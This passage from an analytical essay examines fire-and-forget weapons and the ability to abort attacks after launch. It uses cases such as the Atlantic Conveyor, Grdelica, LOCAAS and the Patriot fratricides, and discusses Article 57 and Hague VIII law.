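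The Navy never fired the missile in combat, but there were reasons to dislike it other than how indiscriminate it was. McGrath was also reluctant to waste an expensive missile on a patch of sea that might be empty. By the time the Navy retired it, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and with it the main reason for having such a weapon. The crews' reluctance to fire is better evidence than the retirement that indiscriminateness counted against the missile, though it rests on one officer's account.

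Scharre calls this Tomahawk the first operational fully autonomous weapon, and Work also classes it as autonomous. The Harpoon, which had a very similar seeker, counts as an ordinary homing missile. On Work's account, a Tomahawk crew knew the bearing and approximate range of the enemy ship they fired at, much as a Harpoon crew would. If only the users' intentions counted, both missiles would be semi-autonomous. But after half an hour, the Tomahawk's search area was so large that no procedure could make it likely that the intended ship was the only one in it. The difference between the two categories is therefore partly one of degree, and carrying more fuel can make a semi-autonomous missile autonomous.

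A later American missile, the LRASM, can fly up to 500 nautical miles (about 930 kilometres), and its designers tried to solve the problem with better recognition. Scharre describes a video from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in which the missile detects five objects, narrows them down to the three that are where the target could be, and compares those until it identifies the cruiser that a sailor selected before launch. In the formula, the circle is still large but d is much smaller. The video does not explain how the missile tells the ships apart, and a promotional simulation is weak evidence that it can do so in a real battle. When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, he chose a datalink rather than autonomy.

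### Two strikes on unintended ships

Missiles with much shorter flights have also hit ships that nobody meant to attack. Two incidents from the 1980s show how the conditions can fail, though they are too few to estimate how often this happens.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine naval jets attacked a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers *Hermes* and *Invincible*. They fired two Exocets, French-built radar-guided missiles, and hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*. Twelve people on board died.

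Brooks (2022), who had served as an officer on the ship, reconstructs the attack in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* from ships' logs, the official inquiry and witness accounts. The pilots detected two large ships behind a smaller one, selected the largest, fired from within 30 miles and turned away. The missiles flew at about ten miles a minute, and their seekers would have switched on about five miles from the target's expected position. Meanwhile, the British fired chaff, radar-reflecting material that gives a seeker a false target. The missiles probably locked onto the chaff briefly, flew through it and had to search again. By then *Hermes* had its bow toward them, while *Atlantic Conveyor* was side-on and so gave a larger radar echo.

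The British government's account agrees on the main point. A minister told Parliament that the missiles had "failed to acquire a warship" and had locked onto *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

Other details remain in dispute. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British group, thought the pilots had probably fired at the frigate *Ambuscade*, the first warship they came across. Brooks concludes that they were aiming at *Hermes*, and other writers have suggested *Invincible*. In none of these accounts did the pilots choose the container ship. Woodward also wrote that the container ship's captain had tried to turn its stern toward the missiles, but the inquiry found that *Hermes* had ordered the turn that exposed the container ship's side. Brooks suspects somebody garbled the order.

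*Atlantic Conveyor* was a merchant ship, but it was carrying military helicopters and cluster bombs and had brought fighter jets to the carriers. Hitting it was a lucky mistake for Argentina, since the British land commander considered its destruction the most serious loss of the war.

It was still a mistake, and it happened even though people had chosen a target and the flight lasted only about three minutes. If the ships had been scattered as thinly as in the calculation above, there would have been a 98 per cent chance that the target was alone after a three-minute flight. But the British ships were sailing within a few miles of each other and putting false targets in front of the missiles. The US autonomy directive now lists decoys and other countermeasures among the causes of failure. Procedures before launch cannot fully prevent failures caused by what the enemy does afterwards. An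 abort would probably not have helped either, because the pilots had already turned away and could not see what the missiles were doing.

On 12 December 1988, a US Navy fighter from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive warhead at an old hulk on a missile range off Hawaii. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that the missile instead locked onto an Indian freighter on the range, the *Jag Vivek*. It tore into the ship's superstructure and killed a crewman.

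This launch met most of the conditions. The Navy had chosen the target, a hulk that was presumably stationary or slow, and the missile could fly for only about six minutes. *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that the Navy had given notice of the exercise four days earlier and that its standard practice was to survey the area for ships and aircraft before firing. But the seeker could evidently home in on a freighter instead of the hulk, so safety depended on keeping other ships away.

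The Navy said the *Jag Vivek* was in restricted waters and had come close enough to the missile's path for it to home in on the ship. The captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said he had been following a course the Navy gave him, and that the Navy had told him 40 minutes before the missile hit that he was clear of the danger area. If he was right, the Navy had lost track of a large ship on its own range in peacetime.

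An abort might have saved a life in this case, but only if someone had been watching. The pilot fired from beyond visual range of both ships, and a Navy spokesman did not know whether the pilot had seen the impact.

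## When did militaries keep a way to call a weapon back, and did it work?

Even if someone had been watching the *Jag Vivek*, they could not have stopped the missile, because the Harpoon had no datalink. Militaries have since put datalinks in several weapons, mostly to retarget them in flight, but have refused to put them in long-range nuclear missiles. The American munition LOCAAS got a datalink after years of argument, but the Pentagon still decided not to field it.

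### LOCAAS

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from trucks and drove off before aircraft could find them. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed around 100 of these launchers, but a 2007 history of guided weapons by CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, says that researchers could not confirm any of them. The US Air Force hoped to do better with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. An aircraft would release small munitions over a wide area, and the munitions would search for targets themselves.

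Each munition weighed 85 pounds (39 kilograms) and had a small jet engine, according to *United States Air Force Precision Engagement against Mobile Targets* (Kosan, 2001), an Air Force major's thesis. Its seeker was a laser radar, which sweeps a beam across the ground, measures the distance to each point and builds a three-dimensional picture. Software compared the shapes in the picture with a library of targets. When it found a match, the munition attacked, and its warhead went off as a penetrating rod, a slug or a burst of fragments, depending on the target.

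LOCAAS could fly for about 30 minutes, so a longer approach left less time to search. In a 2005 test it covered a little over 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, or roughly 300 kilometres per hour. At that speed, flying 70 miles (113 kilometres), the range Work gives, would take about 23 minutes and leave seven for searching. Published figures for the area it could search differ. CSBA gives a goal of 50 square kilometres for each munition, Kosan's figures work out at about 86, and Work gives 160.

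The munition must recognise targets very reliably even in the smallest of these areas. Suppose it examines 50 ordinary vehicles there and has the same small chance p of mistaking each one for a launcher. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. If the munition is wrong about one vehicle in 20, that chance is 92 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent, the munition must be wrong about only one vehicle in 1,000. Kosan reports that in tests the laser radar found 99 per cent of targets and classified 95 per cent of them correctly. Those are good results, but they are little help in estimating how often it would mistake a lorry for a launcher.

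The developers knew about the problem. In slides from a programme briefing that the Federation of American Scientists put online, *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* lists better recognition software as a requirement, to limit false alarms when the munition searches a wide area. According to *Powered LOCAAS ACTD*, a proposal for a large demonstration failed in May 1997, partly because reviewers thought the laser radar and its software were immature, and partly because the Army would not contribute money.

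### Adding a datalink to LOCAAS

The Air Force did add a datalink to LOCAAS, a step missing from Work's account, which says a datalink was too costly and vulnerable to solve the problem of unintended attacks. According to CSBA, the Air Force insisted on the link after comparing LOCAAS with a laser-guided bomb. Such a bomb typically falls for less than 30 seconds, and its operator can call off the attack throughout. LOCAAS might search for much longer, and without the link nobody could intervene. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the munition had become the Air Force's top armament project, but that its future might depend on putting a person in the loop.

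Kosan had argued for keeping a person involved because Serbian forces in Kosovo had mixed their vehicles with civilian refugees in 1999. At the time, only human-guided weapons had even a limited ability to both find and identify a moving vehicle there. Munitions like LOCAAS would not be ready until 2010 at the earliest, and they depended on recognition software that might not work. Kosan wanted the Air Force to buy an improved weapon with a datalink in the meantime.

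The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, tested the link in Florida on 21 October 2005. Space War's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) reprints the company's announcement. While LOCAAS was searching its planned area, an operator used a laptop to redirect it, through a commercial satellite, toward a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range. The operator could also command it to break off or abort. The announcement describes the redirection in detail but does not mention anyone using the abort.

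In the company's description, the operator watched the munition's status and the reported positions of vehicles on a map. This information is enough to send a munition to a more important target, but it would not help much if the software mistook a bus for a launcher, because the map would show a launcher. The developers also meant the link to let one operator control several munitions and use them as scouts (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006, *Powered low cost autonomous attack system*).

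By 2007, CSBA expected the Air Force to let the LOCAAS program end. Work attributes the Pentagon leaders' worry to a rule in the US autonomy directive that requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its users intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The directive dates from 2012, so the rule itself cannot have caused their worry, but the concern behind the rule may have.

CSBA blames a "cultural reluctance" among senior officers to hand attack decisions to software. It suspects the same reluctance led the Army to drop a similar weapon, the Loitering Attack Missile, though it allows that cost may have played a part. The expected price of LOCAAS had more than doubled, from $33,000 in 1998 to $75,000 in 2005, but CSBA points out that even at $100,000 it would have been much cheaper than a cruise missile.

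Work and CSBA broadly agree on what worried the leaders but disagree on whether they were right to worry. Neither explains why a working datalink did not resolve those worries. The link may have solved less than it seemed to, because the Air Force would need many operators with good pictures to check every vehicle that dozens of munitions found. LOCAAS would then lose much of its appeal as a cheap weapon that could search by itself.

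### Tomahawk, Brimstone and loitering munitions

The Tomahawk cruise missile got a datalink mainly so that its operators could change its target in flight. Planners needed days to prepare a route for the early versions, which found their way by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Satellite navigation later made planning much faster, but a flight of 1,000 nautical miles at 350 knots still takes nearly three hours. The Tactical Tomahawk, later known as Block IV, went into production in 2003 and was the first version that operators could retarget after launch. The Navy can send it new coordinates by satellite or switch it to another target stored in its memory.

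According to CSBA, only 20 per cent of aircraft sorties in the 1991 Gulf War received a target, or a new one, after take-off. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 90 per cent received updated target information on the way. These figures suggest that a missile that could not change its target for three hours did not suit this way of fighting.

The new Tomahawk also cost less, at about $950,000 compared with about $2 million for the older versions once all production costs are included. So a datalink doesn't have to make a weapon unaffordable, though it would be a bigger share of the price of a weapon like LOCAAS.

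A crew that can retarget a Tomahawk in flight can also divert it from its original target. CSBA found that, up to 2007, American and British forces had used these missiles only against fixed targets. A building will still be there after three hours, but people may have gone into it. Redirecting the missile helps only if someone is watching the building and can reach the missile's controllers in time.

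Britain's Brimstone is a clearer case of a military restoring control because fire-and-forget was unacceptable. The Royal Air Force brought this anti-tank missile into service in 2005. Its radar seeker could search for armoured vehicles by itself, which suited attacks on tank columns. Crews could not use the missile in Afghanistan, because the rules of engagement required a person to direct it to its target. In 2008 Britain began adding a laser seeker to existing missiles, and Tornado aircraft carried the new version in Afghanistan from 2009. With the laser, a crew could pick out one vehicle and follow it until impact, which also meant they could again abort an attack after launch.

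The ability to call off an attack is a selling point for loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that can circle before they attack. AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator break off an attack if civilians appear or the target moves, and then attack again or choose another target. The operator can do this because the drone sends back video and flies more slowly than a missile.

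Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions from around the world. Manufacturers advertise most of them as needing a person's approval to strike and as letting that person call off the attack. Bode and Watts doubt that this gives the operator much control in practice. As the weapons identify more targets themselves and fly farther for longer, the operator may understand less about what they are approving. Bode and Watts also stress that militaries disclose little about what operators do, so their concern is about a trend, and they did not measure how often people fail to stop a bad attack.

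If the enemy jams the link, a drone that needs an operator's approval does not attack, but a drone that the operator can only veto goes ahead because the veto can't reach it. Requiring approval therefore protects people better when communications fail, but it also makes the drone easier for the enemy to defeat.

### Storm Shadow's crash point

A missile can also call off an attack by itself. Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile that the Royal Air Force first used in Iraq in 2003, cannot receive new orders after launch. Near the end of its flight, it climbs, drops its nose cover and compares the view from an infrared camera with a stored image of the target. If it finds no match, and its planners have judged the risk to the surroundings too high, it flies to a crash point they chose in advance.

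This works without a link, so an enemy cannot jam it. It is also somewhat less crude than an ordinary abort, because someone has already thought about where the missile should come down. But it guards only against attacking something that doesn't look like the intended target. If planners chose the wrong building, or a school group has walked into the right one, the image will still match and the missile will hit it.

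### Why nuclear missiles have no abort

A government that launched a nuclear missile by mistake would have a strong reason to abort it, and time to do so, since an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. During tests, a safety officer can blow up a missile that goes off course. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that no American nuclear missile on operational duty could be destroyed this way.

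This was odd, because in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that each would make every effort to destroy or render harmless any nuclear weapon it launched by accident. Frankel, a physicist, searched archives and asked officials but found no official American study of how to do this after launch.

In Frankel's proposal, sensors would detect every launch and report it to a control centre. Whoever had the authority to order a launch would decide whether the detected launch was authorised. If it was not, a satellite would send the missile a coded signal to destroy itself, preferably while it was still in space. He calculated that the satellite's transmitter would need no more than 12 watts.

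Convincing the target country that the weapon had been disarmed would be harder. If the signal only disarmed the warhead, that country would still see it coming and might retaliate. A conventional explosion could be a trick that left the warhead intact, so Frankel considered setting off a very small nuclear explosion in space, whose X-rays the other country could detect. He suggested diverting cruise missiles, which fly for hours, to an uninhabited place such as the open ocean.

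The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's land-based missiles, had already rejected self-destruct mechanisms. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website, quotes the writer Eric Schlosser as explaining that the command feared the Soviets "might find a way to detonate them all in midflight". An enemy that could do this would have little reason to fear retaliation.

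Frankel separated this fear into two risks, that an enemy might guess the code or might steal it. Guessing is not a serious objection. His code was a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If a missile accepts at most 100 attempts, the chance of guessing its code is about one in 43 million. Even with 1,000 missiles, each with its own code, the chance of an enemy disabling at least one is about one in 43,000.

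Theft is more worrying, because a spy who copied a whole list of codes could disable many missiles at once. Frankel proposed splitting each code among several sites and using the system differently in peacetime and in war. He conceded that these measures would not eliminate the risk, and quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that a president would want to be told there was no risk.

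The disagreement is about which of two rare events is more likely, a mistaken launch or an unnoticed theft of the codes. Frankel thought that during the Cold War an unauthorised launch might have been about as likely as an authorised one. If so, spending nothing on stopping it was hard to defend. But nobody has good estimates of how likely a mistaken launch or an unnoticed theft is, and for the Air Force an abort that failed in the wrong way could undermine the whole deterrent. Work's objection to a link on LOCAAS was similar, but much less was at stake, because if an enemy learned to fake the signal for a conventional missile, the missile's users would lose some missiles and could change the codes.

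### The railway bridge at Grdelica

A crew with a link to its weapon may still not have time to call it back. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American F-15E attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. The bomb had a camera in its nose, and a crew member in the aircraft watched the picture and guided the bomb over a datalink. Shortly before impact, a passenger train came onto the bridge, and the bomb hit it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, which also hit the train. The two strikes killed at least ten people.

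General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, told reporters that the man guiding the first bomb had been staring at his aiming point and noticed the train with less than a second to go. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed NATO's film of the attack, argued that NATO had shown it faster than real time and that the crew had had longer to react. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia concluded that even on Wenz's figures, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

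A falling bomb has to turn much harder to move the same distance sideways in one second than in seven. With a steady sideways acceleration a, it moves a distance d = ½at² in time t, so the acceleration it needs is a = 2d/t². Halving the time quadruples that acceleration. The table is based on the assumption that the operator needs two seconds to understand what they are seeing and react. One g is the acceleration due to gravity.

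| Time left when the train appears | Time left after reacting | To miss by 50 m | To miss by 200 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | None | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 s | 2 s | 2.5 g | 10 g |
| 7 s | 5 s | 0.4 g | 1.6 g |
| 30 s | 28 s | 0.01 g | 0.05 g |

An alert operator with seven seconds could probably have steered the bomb off the bridge, though perhaps not far enough to protect everyone on the train from a large warhead. One second would have been too little time for anyone to do anything. The operator also had to notice the train while concentrating on a small part of the bridge. The committee believed he failed to recognise the train in time, and it did not recommend an investigation.

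Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the second bomb, because the crew knew they had hit a train and had time to come round again before deciding to release another. Clark said they aimed at the far end of the bridge, that smoke and cloud had covered it by the time the bomb arrived, and that the train had slid forward. The committee's members disagreed about whether this attack was reckless. The best opportunity to avoid the second hit came before the crew released the bomb.

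People have also diverted weapons successfully. During the war in Gaza in 2008–09, and again in later fighting there, the Israeli military released aerial footage of missiles that its crews steered away after civilians came into view. The footage shows that a late abort is possible when the operator has a good picture and enough time. It can't establish how often aborts work, because a military chooses what to publish and has little reason to release footage in which the operator reacted too late.

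### Operators who could have stopped the attack

In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq and Kuwait, even though people had the power to prevent it. The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic identification signal. The battery's crew fired in what they thought was self-defence, killing both British airmen.

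CNA (2018), a study by a US research centre that analyses military operations, examines the second case. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An American early warning aircraft was tracking them and had reported them as friendly. The Patriot system was also tracking them, but it did not link its tracks to that report and classified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode. A few seconds later, the system fired automatically and killed the pilot.

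The operator could have prevented this by not giving the order. But he had not been following the information that showed the aircraft was friendly, and he did not check the track before acting. All he saw was a missile coming toward him, so his veto depended on the same wrong classification. A real missile would have left him very little time, so hesitating would have been dangerous.

More time and a better view do not always help, either. CNA describes a February 2010 attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, before which the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the same video reported that children were present, but that report did not reach the American troops who were deciding whether to attack. The crew's descriptions were generally more aggressive than the analysts'. Helicopters fired on the vehicles until their pilots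 saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women. By then the attack had killed or injured 23 civilians, though the pilots' decision to stop probably spared others.

Experiments suggest some reasons why people use a veto badly. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawks and redirect them in flight. Those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well. When one person supervises a group of munitions, their veto over each one therefore gets weaker as the group grows.

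In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a computer or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on the computer too much, while those with the most knowledge were less prone to this. The participants were members of the public with no training in identifying aircraft in combat, so the results may not apply directly to a Patriot crew. But they suggest that a short course on how a system works might make its operators trust it too much.

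### Is control before launch worth more?

CNA concludes from cases like these that governments discussing autonomous weapons pay too much attention to the moment of firing. Soldiers who misidentified people caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and in those cases a person had decided to fire. CNA argues for making the difficult judgments earlier, when people have more time and information.

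The second Patriot case shows what this would involve. Commanders could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the early warning aircraft's crew could have worked to make sure everyone had the same picture of the sky. The Patriot operators' training could have put more emphasis on comparing their own tracks with other reports. The operators could also have consulted a higher headquarters, which might have known more. Any of these steps might have prevented the attack without anyone having to spot the error in the last few seconds.

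CNA also has evidence that such changes work. From 2009, NATO forces in Afghanistan worked harder to learn what normal civilian life looked like in an area and to position troops so they were less likely to need heavy weapons. The number of civilians they killed or injured fell, with no apparent harm to their missions or their own safety. But commanders changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

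A comparison of drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan also supports CNA. Drone crews could watch a target for hours and steer their laser-guided missiles away after launch, yet their rate of incidents with civilian casualties was ten times that of crewed aircraft. CNA attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and cautions that the figure applies to a particular period and set of operations. Still, the comparison suggests that a good view of the target and the ability to divert a missile are not enough to prevent civilian casualties.

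But the cases in CNA's study are mostly attacks that went wrong. If an operator steers a missile away from a child, the incident does not appear in the casualty figures. The study can therefore show that people with a veto still make terrible mistakes, but not how many mistakes the veto has prevented. Comparing the two kinds of control would require records of the attacks that crews called off after launch, which militaries rarely publish.

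The value of being able to abort also depends on the kind of mistake. The Patriot crew could have known before firing that the aircraft was friendly, so better preparation could have prevented that error. At Grdelica, planners might have attacked the bridge when no train was due, though wartime timetables are unreliable. But nobody can know before launch that a particular person will walk up to the target a minute later. A short flight and a quiet place or time make this less likely, but once it happens, only an abort can help. The weapon's users may then also have a legal duty to cancel the attack.

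## What does the law demand of a weapon that cannot be called back?

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel an attack, or at least suspend it, once it is clear that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if it becomes apparent that the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States never joined the protocol, but *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), written by lawyers at the US Naval War College, treats Article 57 as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

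Under a very literal reading, the rule might outlaw every weapon that nobody can stop after firing, including artillery, which the governments negotiating the protocol had no intention of giving up. The harder question is what the rule requires of someone who has already fired.

### Who has to cancel, and when

The treaty's clause on cancelling attacks makes no exception for cases where cancelling is difficult. The customary rule, as the ICRC states it, is less strict and requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. Several weapons treaties define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. Schmitt and Thurnher ask what a reasonable attacker would do, and they include the survival of the crew and the weapon among the considerations. An ICRC online casebook also lists the availability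 of alternatives and the need to save certain weapons for more important targets as factors.

Under this test, the man guiding the first bomb at Grdelica had no duty to divert it if he had less than a second to do so. If he had seven seconds, he probably did have that duty, provided he had recognised the train, because the duty begins only when the problem "becomes apparent".

That condition gives crews an awkward incentive to turn away after firing, since they are then unlikely to learn anything that would oblige them to cancel. Article 57 partly makes up for this by also requiring attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. The ICRC thinks they must keep gathering information during the attack where feasible, but this may well not be feasible for a pilot escaping from enemy fighters.

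Someone other than the pilot may be better placed to know that an attack should be cancelled. The parts of Article 57 about checking the target and choosing the weapon apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the clause on cancelling names nobody, so it is natural to read it as also covering the people who carry out the attack. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, discusses an F-16 pilot who bombs through bad weather without seeing the target, relying on superiors and the aircraft's computer for almost everything. Jensen also quotes a cyber warfare manual's view that anyone who learns that a target is protected must take appropriate steps, even if they did not plan or approve the attack. By the same logic, a radar controller who realises that an AMRAAM is heading for an airliner should try to stop it, if there is any way to.

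However, the protocol may not cover that AMRAAM. Under Article 49(3), these rules apply to fighting that may affect civilians on land, and otherwise leave the law of sea and air warfare unchanged. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", which the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, distinguishes from "all feasible" ones. The duty to cancel clearly covers a Javelin fired at a tank but may not cover a Harpoon fired at a ship.

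Lawyers argued about this gap in the 1980s. In *Beyond Hague VIII*, Letts (2014), a former Australian naval officer, takes the view found in many military manuals that much of the protocol's protection for civilians is customary law, and so binds navies regardless of what Article 49 covers.

### Does the duty end at launch?

Jensen accepts that nobody can cancel certain attacks, such as launching a missile or firing a field gun, once they have begun. Until then, the user must keep checking and call off the attack if a change of circumstances makes it unlawful. This duty no longer applies once the missile is in the air, because the user cannot call it back.

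Schmitt and Thurnher do not go quite that far, but they too expect launch to be the last chance for human judgment in some cases, such as when a weapon works underwater or the enemy is jamming communications. A user who knows this must take more care before launch. The longer a weapon acts on old instructions, the more likely it is to do something its commander did not foresee, and the less reasonable the decision to launch it becomes. By the time the weapon arrives, for example, people near the target may no longer follow the daily routine that planners studied.

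On this view, the user must take the precautions before launch. Boulanin and colleagues describe the legal standard for autonomous weapons as requiring users to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them. The user of a missile with a short flight can have that certainty without being able to stop the missile.

The ICRC objects to letting attackers use their own choice of weapon as an excuse. Article 57 also requires them to take feasible precautions when they choose the means of attack. The ICRC argues that if an army could have used a weapon that let a person intervene to prevent harm to civilians, the law may have required it to use that weapon. It also argues that instructions given in advance cannot be enough by themselves, since otherwise there would be no continuing duty to cancel an attack. The ICRC is writing about autonomous weapons, but Article 57 does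 not distinguish between those and missiles.

The two sides partly agree, because Schmitt and Thurnher also consider the choice of weapon the central issue. In their view, an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm to civilians, work as well and not put its operator at significant risk. But they compare the total harm expected from each weapon, so an accurate weapon that cannot be called back could be preferable to an inaccurate one that can. The ICRC puts more weight on the ability to abort and wants a person to be able to monitor autonomous weapons and switch them off in time.

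The value of an abort depends heavily on how long the missile flies. Suppose civilians wander close to a target at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that someone does so during a flight of t hours is 1 − exp(−t/5). A Dragon takes 11.2 seconds to fly 1,000 metres, so the chance is about one in 1,600. If the gunner notices and steers away in half of these cases, the abort prevents one incident in about 3,200 shots. Over the same number of shots, enemy fire would kill or wound between 640 and 1,060 gunners, by the estimate that GAO cited for a European war. Under any sensible reading of "feasible", an army would not have to keep using the Dragon just because its gunner can abort.

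For a weapon that flies for half an hour, the chance that someone comes near the target rises to 9.5 per cent, and an abort that works half the time prevents about one incident in every 21 flights. If the operator can watch the target through a datalink from somewhere safe, choosing a weapon without a link seems hard to justify in law unless that weapon is better for civilians in some other way.

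This argument has a gap, though, because Schmitt and Thurnher compare a weapon with others that are "readily available". An army that has bought only Javelins cannot give its gunners the fibre-optic missile it turned down years earlier, so a purchasing decision can remove the alternative before Article 57 applies to any attack. The rule has more effect where a military keeps both kinds of missile, as the US Army did with the laser and radar Hellfires.

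Article 36 of the protocol requires a legal review of new weapons, but reviewers have to determine only whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. They do not have to consider whether a more controllable design was available.

Jensen also holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to information from outside or from its own sensors. The reason for exempting missiles is not obvious. It may be that a person has already checked a missile's target, whereas nobody has checked an autonomous weapon's. Storm Shadow flies to a crash point if its camera does not find the expected target, which suggests that a weapon could meet Jensen's requirement without any link to a person.

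### One launch, several strikes

Under Article 49, any act of violence against an enemy counts as an attack, even if its purpose is defensive. The article does not specify when an attack begins or ends. That omission matters a good deal for a weapon that can strike several times, though hardly at all for a Javelin.

Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that makes six strikes over two hours. Five destroy tanks in open country, and the sixth destroys an army lorry parked beside a crowded bus. If the operation counts as one attack, the commander can weigh all the civilian deaths against all six military gains, and destroying the five tanks may outweigh the deaths on the bus. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander has to justify the strike on the lorry by itself, which would be very difficult.

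The duty to cancel an attack also depends on when the attack begins. If it begins only when the weapon detects a target, there is no attack to cancel while the weapon is searching. The duty would then apply only in the last moments, when no person is involved.

The ICRC proposes to treat each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. People have to make the legal assessments, and if the weapon then acts alone, they can make them only before activation. The CCW's amended mines protocol gives this view some support, because it applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. Under this interpretation, the user has to be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active.

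However, ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that attackers should judge military advantage from the attack as a whole, and the US military's legal manual takes a similar position. The ICRC partly agrees. If loitering munitions destroy an air defence network one radar at a time, the user may consider the larger aim when judging each strike. But even an attack "as a whole" must have defined limits, so a commander cannot group unrelated strikes just because the same weapon carried them out.

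### Mines and torpedoes in 1907

Governments have also written specific rules for weapons that go on acting after their users lose control of them. The earliest concern the sea. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, navies laid thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports, which damaged merchant ships during and after the war. According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a legal experts' workshop, the dominant naval powers at the time wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, while emerging naval powers wanted to keep them to slow pursuers and blockade ports.

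Hague Convention VIII of 1907 was the compromise. In the English text published by the U.S. State Department, Article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after "the person who laid them ceases to control them". It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless when they have missed. The one-hour limit allowed a fleeing warship to drop mines in front of its pursuers without leaving them for a merchant ship to hit the next day.

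Of these treaties, this one comes closest to regulating the loss of control itself, because its one-hour limit starts when control ends. Yet for up to an hour it permits a mine to drift uncontrolled, able to sink a merchant ship as easily as a warship, and it does not require anyone to be able to switch the mine off.

The torpedo is an even closer parallel to the fire-and-forget missile. A torpedo in 1907 could not be recalled after launch, but the delegates required only that it become harmless if it missed. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, found that the drafters hardly discussed torpedoes except to distinguish them from mines. The treaty is therefore only weak evidence that governments considered the inability to abort an attack and approved of it, and no evidence that they found it unacceptable.

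In practice, the rule has meant that torpedoes sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of their run. It is harder to apply to homing torpedoes. An unguided torpedo has missed once it passes the ship, but a homing torpedo may turn round, search again and find a different ship. Nasu and Letts point out that it is also unclear when an armed underwater drone that guides itself has missed its target.

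Hague VIII also had large loopholes. Article 2 forbade laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, so a government needed only to claim a second purpose. Countries whose mines did not meet the convention's requirements had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

The treaty's worst flaw was that, under Article 7, it applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined it. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists Bulgaria as having signed the *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* but shows no ratification, so Bulgaria's entry into the First World War in 1915 would have been enough to make the treaty inapplicable. It has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, considers that the mining campaigns of both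 world wars clearly showed how inadequate the rules were.

The rules have had more influence as customary law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law by not warning shipping about mines it had laid in Nicaraguan waters. In *International Law on Naval Mines*, Plotnikov (2025) could not establish whether Hague VIII formally binds Ukraine, but found strong grounds to believe that Ukraine complies with it.

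According to Letts, one of the customary principles requires navies either to keep some control over the mines they lay or to be able to make them safe if they lose control. A mine that reliably switches itself off would seem to satisfy this principle even if nobody could send it an order.

### CAPTOR and mines that recognise their targets

The mine rules in Hague VIII did not strictly cover the American CAPTOR mine, because it responded to sound and not to contact. Military Periscope, a military reference service, describes a container that held a Mk 46 torpedo, a library of acoustic signatures and a device for analysing threats. Hague VIII still required the torpedo to become harmless after a miss.

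According to the Chatham House summary, customary law covers such mines but is more lenient about those that can tell targets apart. These mines do not need to become inactive if they break loose, because their users should program them to attack only legitimate targets.

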